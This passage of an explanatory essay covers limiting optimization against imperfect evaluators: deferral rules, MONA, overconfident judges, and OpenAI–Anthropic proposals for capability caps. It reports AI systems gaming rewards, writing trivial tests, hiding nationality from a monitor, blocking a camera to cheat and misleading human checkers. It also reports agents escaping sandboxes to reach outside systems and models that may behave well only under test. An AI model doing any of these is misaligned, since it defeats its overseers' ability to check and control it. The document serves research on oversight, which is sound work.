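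The held-out evaluator also becomes less independent with use. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by its score is weak optimization against it. But developers who run hundreds of experiments and keep whatever raises that score are also optimizing against it, even if no training run uses it directly.

### A separate threshold for each reward

When a system trains on several rewards at once, a single stopping time may not suit all of them, because one reward may already be misleading while another is still useful. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each reward its own threshold, called a proxy point, which is the reward value at which a separate evaluation score peaks.

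Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold evaluator was an average of other measures of lexical quality and diversity. When they maximized either reward alone, the gold evaluator's score rose and then fell. The best pair of thresholds differed from the two values they found by maximizing each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated and raising one affected the other.

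The most successful version of the method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to reach its threshold and stay there. Training automatically raises the weight on a reward that is too low and lowers the weight on one that is too high. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. Training can then continue without driving the rewards ever higher, so stopping at exactly the right time matters much less. The method remained more stable than ordinary training when the researchers tripled the length of the runs.

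The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high also gave a worse result. A threshold that works for one training method may not work for another, because policies with the same proxy score can differ in true quality.

Finding the thresholds initially took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a search that adjusts them during a single run, with occasional queries to the gold evaluator. It performed well with much less computation, but one search settled on a pair of thresholds that beat nearby pairs but was not the best overall. The range of reasonable thresholds was also small, which made the search easier. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model, using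 a gold model to locate the proxy point. It repeated the procedure several times and used the most conservative value, which leaves a margin for variation between runs.

All of these searches need some access to the true objective, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. They suggest that developers with enough resources could pause training periodically and ask people to rate the current model. This would show where the reward models' scores stop matching the human ratings, but not where the raters become unreliable.

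## Deferring tasks the evaluator cannot judge

Early stopping limits how hard a system optimizes, whatever the task. Developers can also limit which tasks it optimizes by deferring those the evaluator can't judge, which means declining to optimize them or passing them to someone else. For example, they could train the report-writing assistant hard on literature summaries, which the reviewer judges well, and leave out reports that depend on statistics. The assistant can still write statistical reports as it did before training, but developers don't train it to make them more appealing to a reviewer who can't check them.

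Deferral requires a yes-or-no decision about each task, and that decision usually rests on the evaluator's own estimate of its competence.

### Chow's rule

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard rule for this decision to work by Chow in 1970. Let a wrong judgement cost 1 and a deferral cost d. If the evaluator judges a task correctly with probability p, proceeding costs 1 − p on average, so the evaluator should proceed only if

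p ≥ 1 − d

If an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, d is 0.1 and the evaluator needs to be at least 90% sure to judge the task instead of deferring it. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the evaluator needs to be at least 99% sure. It only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), d is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

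*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents the rule as optimal for someone who knows the true probabilities, but an evaluator has only estimates. Suppose a reviewer feels 95% sure about each of 1,000 statistical reports but is right about only 80% of them. With d = 0.1, the threshold is 90%, so the reviewer judges them all, expecting 50 errors and making 200. Deferring every report would have been only as bad as 100 errors, so following the rule doubled the loss. The reviewer could not discover this from their own records, because only a stronger evaluator could count the errors.

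Raising the threshold to 96% would stop the reviewer from judging these reports, but also from judging others on which its 95% confidence is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, the developers could set a stricter threshold for statistics than for prose if someone has measured the reviewer's accuracy on each.

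When a search selects the output, p has to be the chance that the evaluator is right about that output. Suppose the reviewer correctly judges 95% of sound drafts and 95% of unsound ones, and 100 of 1,000 drafts are sound. The reviewer passes 95 sound drafts and 45 unsound ones, so if the assistant submits only drafts that pass, about a third of its submissions are unsound. The expected loss from proceeding is then 0.32 per report, more than three times the loss from deferring, even though the reviewer's average accuracy of 95% seemed to satisfy the rule.

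### Trading coverage for accuracy

In selective prediction, an evaluator's coverage is the share of cases it keeps rather than defers. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the evaluator's confidence is informative, also lowers the error rate among the cases it keeps.

Learning to defer trains a function to decide whether the system answers each case or passes it to one of several experts. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats simple abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant cost. According to *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), the experts can be human specialists or large, expensive models. Developers can train the system and the deferral function together, or leave a finished system unchanged and train only the deferral function. The second option helps when they cannot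 access the system's training data.

Deferral can work well when a stronger evaluator is available. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap commercial judge called JEV, which returns a verdict and a probability without written reasoning. When the probability was below 90%, JEV deferred the case to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement. On 1,610 held-out comparisons, JEV deferred 31.5% of the cases. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra alone was right 92.5% of the time, and it cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra for every case. On the harder of the two benchmarks, which tests whether answers to difficult problems are correct, JEV deferred 65% of the cases.

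Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose thresholds that guarantee a given level of agreement with human raters. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, their method guaranteed more than 80% while still judging almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee covers agreement with the raters, so it does not protect against the raters' mistakes.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply a similar method to factual questions, where a reference answer shows whether the judge was right. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The researchers set both uncertainty thresholds on cases with known answers, using an upper confidence limit on the error rate. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below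 5%, they need at least 59 accepted cases, even if the judge makes no errors on them.

Average error rates on new cases stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. Coverage varied much more. The table shows what share of answers a judge with 14 billion parameters could keep on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Permitted error rate | Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model | Answers from a 70-billion-parameter model |
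|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 7% |
| 15% | 64% | 31% |
| 20% | 86% | 53% |
| 25% | 100% | 76% |

The judges generally had to abstain more often on the larger model's answers. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to the answers' greater diversity and the knowledge needed to check them. If this pattern holds more widely, a fixed evaluator will have to defer more tasks as systems improve. But at a permitted error rate of 20%, the smallest judge kept more of the larger model's answers than of the smaller model's on three of the four question sets.

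A stricter threshold doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of language models predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with the real results was 0.14 over all cases, 0.29 over the 49% with a clear majority, and 0.27 over the 25% where the panel was unanimous. These figures are very uncertain, so the small decline may be noise, but abstaining on more cases brought no visible benefit.

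### Who receives a deferred task

All of these methods need somewhere to send difficult cases, or at least a stronger evaluator to set the threshold. The obvious choice is a specialist. For example, the reviewer can pass a statistical report to a statistician, and developers can then optimize against the statistician's judgement.

Sending a case to a second evaluator can't fix an error that both evaluators make, as Li and colleagues point out. On the harder benchmark, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors but also made the other 15.

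When even the best available evaluator cannot judge a task, developers have no specialist left to ask. A slower process may still help, because the same people can find errors in a month that they would miss in an hour. If it does, developers should have counted that process as the best available evaluator from the start. Once they have exhausted such options, they can only postpone the task or refuse to optimize it.

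Postponing a task makes sense when later events will settle the matter, as they do for a forecast. For other tasks, developers would be waiting, perhaps forever, for an evaluation method that nobody has invented. Papers sometimes describe refusal as deferral to people. Badshah and colleagues, for example, flag uncertain cases "for human review", but note that they did not implement the review and excluded those cases.

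Postponing or refusing a task also changes d. When a specialist is available, d is little more than the specialist's fee, but when nobody is available, d is the value of the improvement that developers give up. If that value is high, it pushes developers to accept less certain judgements.

### MONA limits plans to the overseer's foresight

Refusing every task whose outcome is hard to judge would exclude most long projects. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes a way to train on long tasks without rewarding plans that the overseer can't foresee. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

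Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. It can therefore discover that an odd first step pays off later, even if nobody understands why. MONA trains each action to maximize only

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to, and later rewards do not affect how the agent learns to take earlier actions. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns only steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

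The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored higher than the MONA model on the measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models received the same feedback at each step. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers instructed the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

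In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

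In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid this information. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but the monitor may not have been the cause.

The third setting was a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box falling in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and never after MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth setting, a series of auctions, but ordinary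 reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion they expected, so the auctions could not test whether MONA prevents it.

The overseer's foresight determines how good a MONA agent can become. If the overseer has perfect foresight, the agent finds the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would finish the task from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best next step at every point. But the agent has no reason to learn a move whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant.

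This is a cap set by the evaluator's competence, and it works differently from a KL penalty. Farquhar and colleagues object that an action's distance from the original policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous it is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that developers can't easily choose the strength of a penalty, or the quantile for a quantilizer, if they can't detect the failures they are trying to prevent. With MONA, the overseer doesn't need to recognize a bad plan. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah summarize the paper's aim as getting agents to follow long-term strategies that people can predict, even if people wouldn't notice the bad ones.

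The protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the hidden use of nationality returned. Passing the prediction to a more capable forecaster carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve a trick they don't understand.

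Replacing the overseer with a trained model can also greatly reduce performance. In Heath's small pilot, the best agent trained this way never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the gap to too little optimization. The pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so the gap may shrink with longer training.

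MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than what they can evaluate accurately. Like Chow's rule, this advice requires designers to know what they can evaluate accurately.

### Whether evaluators know what they cannot judge

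*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of language models used as judges significantly overstates how often they are right. In an example from Li and colleagues, three judges had to decide, without any reference material, whether general prose responses contained false claims. Their verdicts matched human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, little better than guessing, while their average confidence ranged from 91% to 96%. JEV's confidence did not distinguish its correct verdicts from its errors at all, so no confidence threshold could have helped.

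Even a good evaluator may never defer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) studied language models that graded answers to medical questions. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so they flagged none of their errors for a physician to review.

Developers can try to correct overconfidence by comparing a judge's confidence with its past accuracy. Li and colleagues fitted a correction for JEV on a small sample from each of three benchmarks. On new cases, the correction improved the probabilities for one benchmark and worsened them for the other two. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) asks whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another, and treats a failure to transfer as a danger even when nobody optimizes against the judge.

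Optimization can mislead people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

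The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The second had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the human verdicts considerably:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
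|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, people ended up doing worse than chance on two-choice questions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the decline. After training, people also accepted more wrong answers with full confidence, though for programs the increase was mostly at 75% confidence.

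These confidence ratings are weaker evidence about deferral than they seem, because the pay discouraged programmers from expressing doubt. A programmer who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong earned $2 for answering "unsure", but an average of $5 for picking a side with full confidence. Wen and colleagues advise against reading the ratings as true probabilities. A study of deferral would have to pay people for declining to judge when they should.

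The training setup has also drawn serious criticism. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, accuracy fell somewhat, as it had in the original study, where it went from about 52% to 50%. With full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall.

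*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* closely examines only one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. It reports that, in the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to check. It accepts that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues answer, in a reply published with it, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

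The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it makes the experiment more relevant to deferral. The reward model had never seen the passage and couldn't judge answers about it, so by Chow's rule it should have deferred nearly every question. It scored the answers anyway, and the model trained on those scores became better at persuading people who did have the passage. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing information, along with their other changes, optimization made the answers more accurate.

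### Outputs that look easy to judge

In Wen and colleagues' study, training removed many of the signs that normally make people suspicious. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented nonsensical evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were plausible. Incorrect programs used to fail the first test a person wrote, but after training they could pass all of the person's tests.

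Polished writing can have a similar effect on automated judges. Li and colleagues report that, among verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer in a pair was the more elaborately written one, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was.

A deferral rule can make this worse if deferred outputs earn no reward. Suppose the assistant writes three kinds of statistical report. Half are sound and explain their methods in full, which makes the reviewer unsure, so the reviewer defers them and they earn 0 points. Another 40% are sound and simple, and earn 1 point. The remaining 10% leave out the difficult step and reach a bold but unsound conclusion. The reviewer is confident about these and gives them 2 points. The table shows how training with a KL penalty β changes the mixture:

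| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 50% | 21% | 6% |
| Accepted and sound | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| Accepted and unsound | 10% | 32% | 61% |
| Unsound share of accepted reports | 20% | 40% | 65% |

The reviewer defers fewer and fewer reports, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted reports that are unsound more than triples. A threshold that developers set before training does not prevent this. The guarantee from Badshah and colleagues assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, and training against the judge changes that distribution. The researchers found that the thresholds still worked three months later, when web searches returned many different pages, but that change did not come from pressure to win the judge's approval.

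Developers can remove some of this incentive by deciding whether to defer a task before the system produces anything. For example, they might defer every task that calls for statistical inference, however simple the finished report looks. The system then can't earn reward by making a hard task look easy. But this rule also defers some tasks the reviewer could have judged, and it fails when a task unexpectedly turns out to need statistics. Developers also need a record of which kinds of task the reviewer judges well, supplied by someone other than the reviewer.

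## What the cap costs in capability

When developers defer a report that the reviewer could have judged, they give up an improvement and gain no safety. Every cap causes some losses of this kind. Developers forgo gains on the tasks they still optimize, don't optimize other tasks at all, and may fall behind competitors who accept no cap.

How much capability a cap sacrifices depends on the alternative. If no better evaluator exists, the alternative is to optimize harder against the current one. Past the peak of the rise-and-fall curve, that makes the system worse, so a cap at the peak loses no real quality on the tasks it permits. Developers lose real quality only if they set the cap below the peak, for example to leave a safety margin.

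### Diminishing returns on permitted tasks

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the quality of ordinary outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and K nats of KL divergence can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The table compares this ceiling with what best-of-n selection achieves when the evaluator is perfect:

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible gain | Candidates compared | Gain from best-of-n selection |
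|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41σ | 6 | 1.3σ |
| 4 | 2.83σ | 147 | 2.6σ |
| 9 | 4.24σ | 22,000 | 4.0σ |

The first nat can add 1.41σ, but the ninth can add only 0.24σ. A cap of 4 nats instead of 9 lowers the ceiling by a third, to 2.83σ above the average, and requires over 99% fewer candidates. An output at that ceiling is better than 99.8% of ordinary ones, so a user might hardly notice the difference in everyday writing or customer service.

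On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping moderately early also loses little of the gain, because the curves are nearly flat around the peak. Best-of-n selection keeps 91% of its highest gain when stopped at half the KL divergence of the peak, and 75% when stopped at a quarter. Reinforcement learning keeps 95% and 85%. Going past the peak loses more. At four times the KL divergence of the peak, best-of-n selection has lost all of its gain and reinforcement learning has lost 39%.

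Karwowski and colleagues found that their very cautious stopping rule gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward.

### When the value lies in rare outputs

The square-root ceiling depends on the normal distribution, in which the best of a million outputs is only about five standard deviations above the average. Some tasks have a very different distribution. For example, an attempt at an open mathematical problem is usually worth nothing but occasionally worth a great deal.

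Suppose that one attempt in a million is a correct proof, and that a perfect checker finds any correct proof among the attempts. With 147 attempts, which use about 4 nats, the chance of success is 0.015%. With 22,000 attempts it is 2.2%, and with a million attempts, or 12.8 nats, it is 63%. That last gain is about 630 standard deviations of ordinary performance, whereas the square-root formula would allow 5.1. A cap of 4 nats therefore gives up almost all of the possible gain here, compared with a third of the ceiling in the table.

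The type of cap matters too. A quantilizer that can make an output at most 147 times as likely leaves the chance of a correct proof at 0.015%, while a KL budget of 4 nats could in principle let training raise it to about one in three. But the same budget would let training raise the chance of a rare disaster just as much if the evaluator overrates it. Developers can't apply the looser cap to proofs and the stricter one to disasters unless the evaluator can tell them apart.

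New drugs have the same lopsided payoff, since most candidate molecules fail and a few are extremely valuable. But a program can't check a drug as it can check a proof, and searching hard for molecules that score well on a predictive model turns up ones with inflated scores, as it does with protein designs. Developers can reduce the loss by using the model lightly, to choose a varied set of molecules for the laboratory, and then selecting strictly on the experimental results. The number of experiments they can afford then limits the search.

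### Tasks left out

When developers defer a task, users lose only the improvement that training would have brought, unless the developers also make the system refuse the task.

Counting deferred tasks is a poor way to measure the loss, because tasks that are hard to judge are often the ones where people most want help. Suppose the report-writing assistant handles 100 reports, the reviewer can judge 70 of them, and training would improve them all equally. If each improvement is worth the same, the developers lose 30% of the benefit by deferring the other 30. If an improvement to a deferred report is worth five times as much, because people need more help with statistics than with prose, they lose 68%.

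This calculation assumes that training would have improved the deferred reports. Without an evaluator who understands statistics, training might only have made them more persuasive, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where approval rose but correctness hardly changed. The large loss comes from not having a statistician. Developers who don't have one could lose much less by deferring, or even gain from it.

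### Whether a capped system can exceed its evaluator

A system capped at its evaluator's competence can still do better work than the evaluator, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Most people would need a while to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051, yet they can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, an editor may be able to pick the best of sixteen drafts without being able to write any of them, and a system trained on the editor's choices can become a better writer than the editor.

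Where checking is very reliable, the cap can be so high that it hardly restricts the system. In 2026, for example, AI systems wrote proofs of new mathematical results in formal languages, and a program verified every step. The program couldn't find such proofs itself, but it could still support a very intense search because it would reject a flawed proof no matter how many attempts the systems made.

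A narrower worry remains, because optimization can't reliably push a system towards qualities that its evaluator fails to recognize. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues doubted that MONA would find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. A system may still have such qualities from pretraining or from how it generalizes. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the student models often did better than the weaker supervisors whose labels they learned from.

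An evaluator also has to be more reliable when good answers are rarer. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones. If a system gets 5% of its attempts right, 98% of the answers that pass are correct. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 10,000 is right, only 9% of the answers that pass are correct, even though the checker's error rates are the same.

Even a perfect proof checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has translated the problem wrongly, perhaps with a definition that no object satisfies, a trivial proof will pass. Experts still have to read the statement and its definitions, though this is much less work than reading the proof.

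Other checks cover only part of the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on AI security startup Gray Swan's benchmark of how often agents exploit a flawed check instead of doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and above 10% for models from several other developers. Gray Swan warns that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If each carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

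Some work is harder to judge than to produce. An assistant can write a confident claim about a dataset in a second, and a statistician may need a week to refute it. Nobody can tell whether a thirty-year pension policy is good by reading it. The argument that checking is easier than producing therefore doesn't justify raising the cap on tasks like these.

### Proposals to cap whole models

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on the capability of AI models as a whole. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen and is lower for better models. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the model's average loss in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the logarithm is natural,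 as is usual, a value of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

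The figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so they describe prediction of code more than of ordinary prose. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value. The change in mathematics was sudden. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would probably not keep up.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the essay sets no first limit or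 date.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the post's two principles: limits on how much smarter than people AI may become should rise as safety measures improve, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

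Altman and Brockman believe that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This goes further than the case for a cap on optimization, because it implies that a limit would be necessary even if evaluators made no errors.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. His main objection is that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

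The comparison that Kaplan draws between OpenAI's own models makes the point well. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of the article, gives the figures, with capability measured on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
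| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their index rose from 130 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi infers from OpenAI's graph that most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from training after pretraining, because pretraining changed little in those almost three years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrict more now than it would have then.

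Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, and to respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning. According to ITHome, Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly train agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. This is a serious objection for anyone worried about evaluator error, because a limit meant to slow AI down could lead developers to optimize harder against the evaluators they have.

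Models with more pretraining may even behave better. On Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan cautions that the larger ones are also more aware of being evaluated, so they may behave better only during tests.

Kaplan recommends combining several measures instead of using a single threshold on loss. They include benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

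Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. In the essay, Pachocki already concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, that the measure doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki also calls for using perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan's examples show that a limit based on loss alone would fail, but loss could still be one measure among several.

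### Capability and optimization strength

Limiting what a model can do is different from limiting how hard it optimizes a given score. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model had only 8 billion parameters, far below any limit meant for frontier models, yet training against a crude proxy ruined its answers. A far more capable model that returns the best of four drafts is optimizing very little.

The limits also address different problems. A cap on optimization strength addresses errors in the score. In pretraining, the real next token supplies the correct answer, so developers have little reason to worry that a low loss on new text merely reflects a judge's blind spots. A perplexity limit addresses concerns about what the finished model will be able to do and whether anyone will be able to follow its reasoning.

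Limiting either pretraining or optimization changes how much capability is lost by limiting the other. Suppose better pretraining raises the share of correct answers to a hard problem from one in a million to one in a hundred. Restricting the system to its correct answers then takes 4.6 nats of optimization instead of 13.8, so a tight cap on optimization sacrifices much less capability. Limiting pretraining has the opposite effect and makes strong optimization more tempting. But better pretraining can also make harmful plans easier to find. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

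Developers could also restrain reinforcement learning directly. In September, Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a step is acceptably safe, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability substantially. A safety case could include a cap on optimization strength, but the developer would have to justify the level it chose.

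### Competitors without a cap

A company can lose customers by capping optimization even when the cap makes its product better. In Wahi's five-output example, choosing the best of a hundred candidates instead of eight raises evaluator A's score but more than halves the true score. Customers who judge products much as evaluator A does will prefer the worse product. They will discover this only if later events reveal it, and the company may have removed its cap by then.

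A limit on capability creates a more straightforward pressure, because the rival's product may really be better. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними* relays The Guardian's account that the pause followed tests in which agents left their isolated environment and accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI had already stopped training for two weeks in July, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic has similarly delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

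A News reports that OpenAI cites the cost of its pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep a cautious company from falling behind. The reasoning is sound if the standards bind everyone who matters. A company that expects its rivals to ignore the limit has a motive to ignore it too. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

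Competition pushes even companies that favour restraint to develop AI faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down.

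Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that this requires some idea of how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington who favoured widening the lead first, and none had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, democracies will never be able to adopt a limit under this argument.

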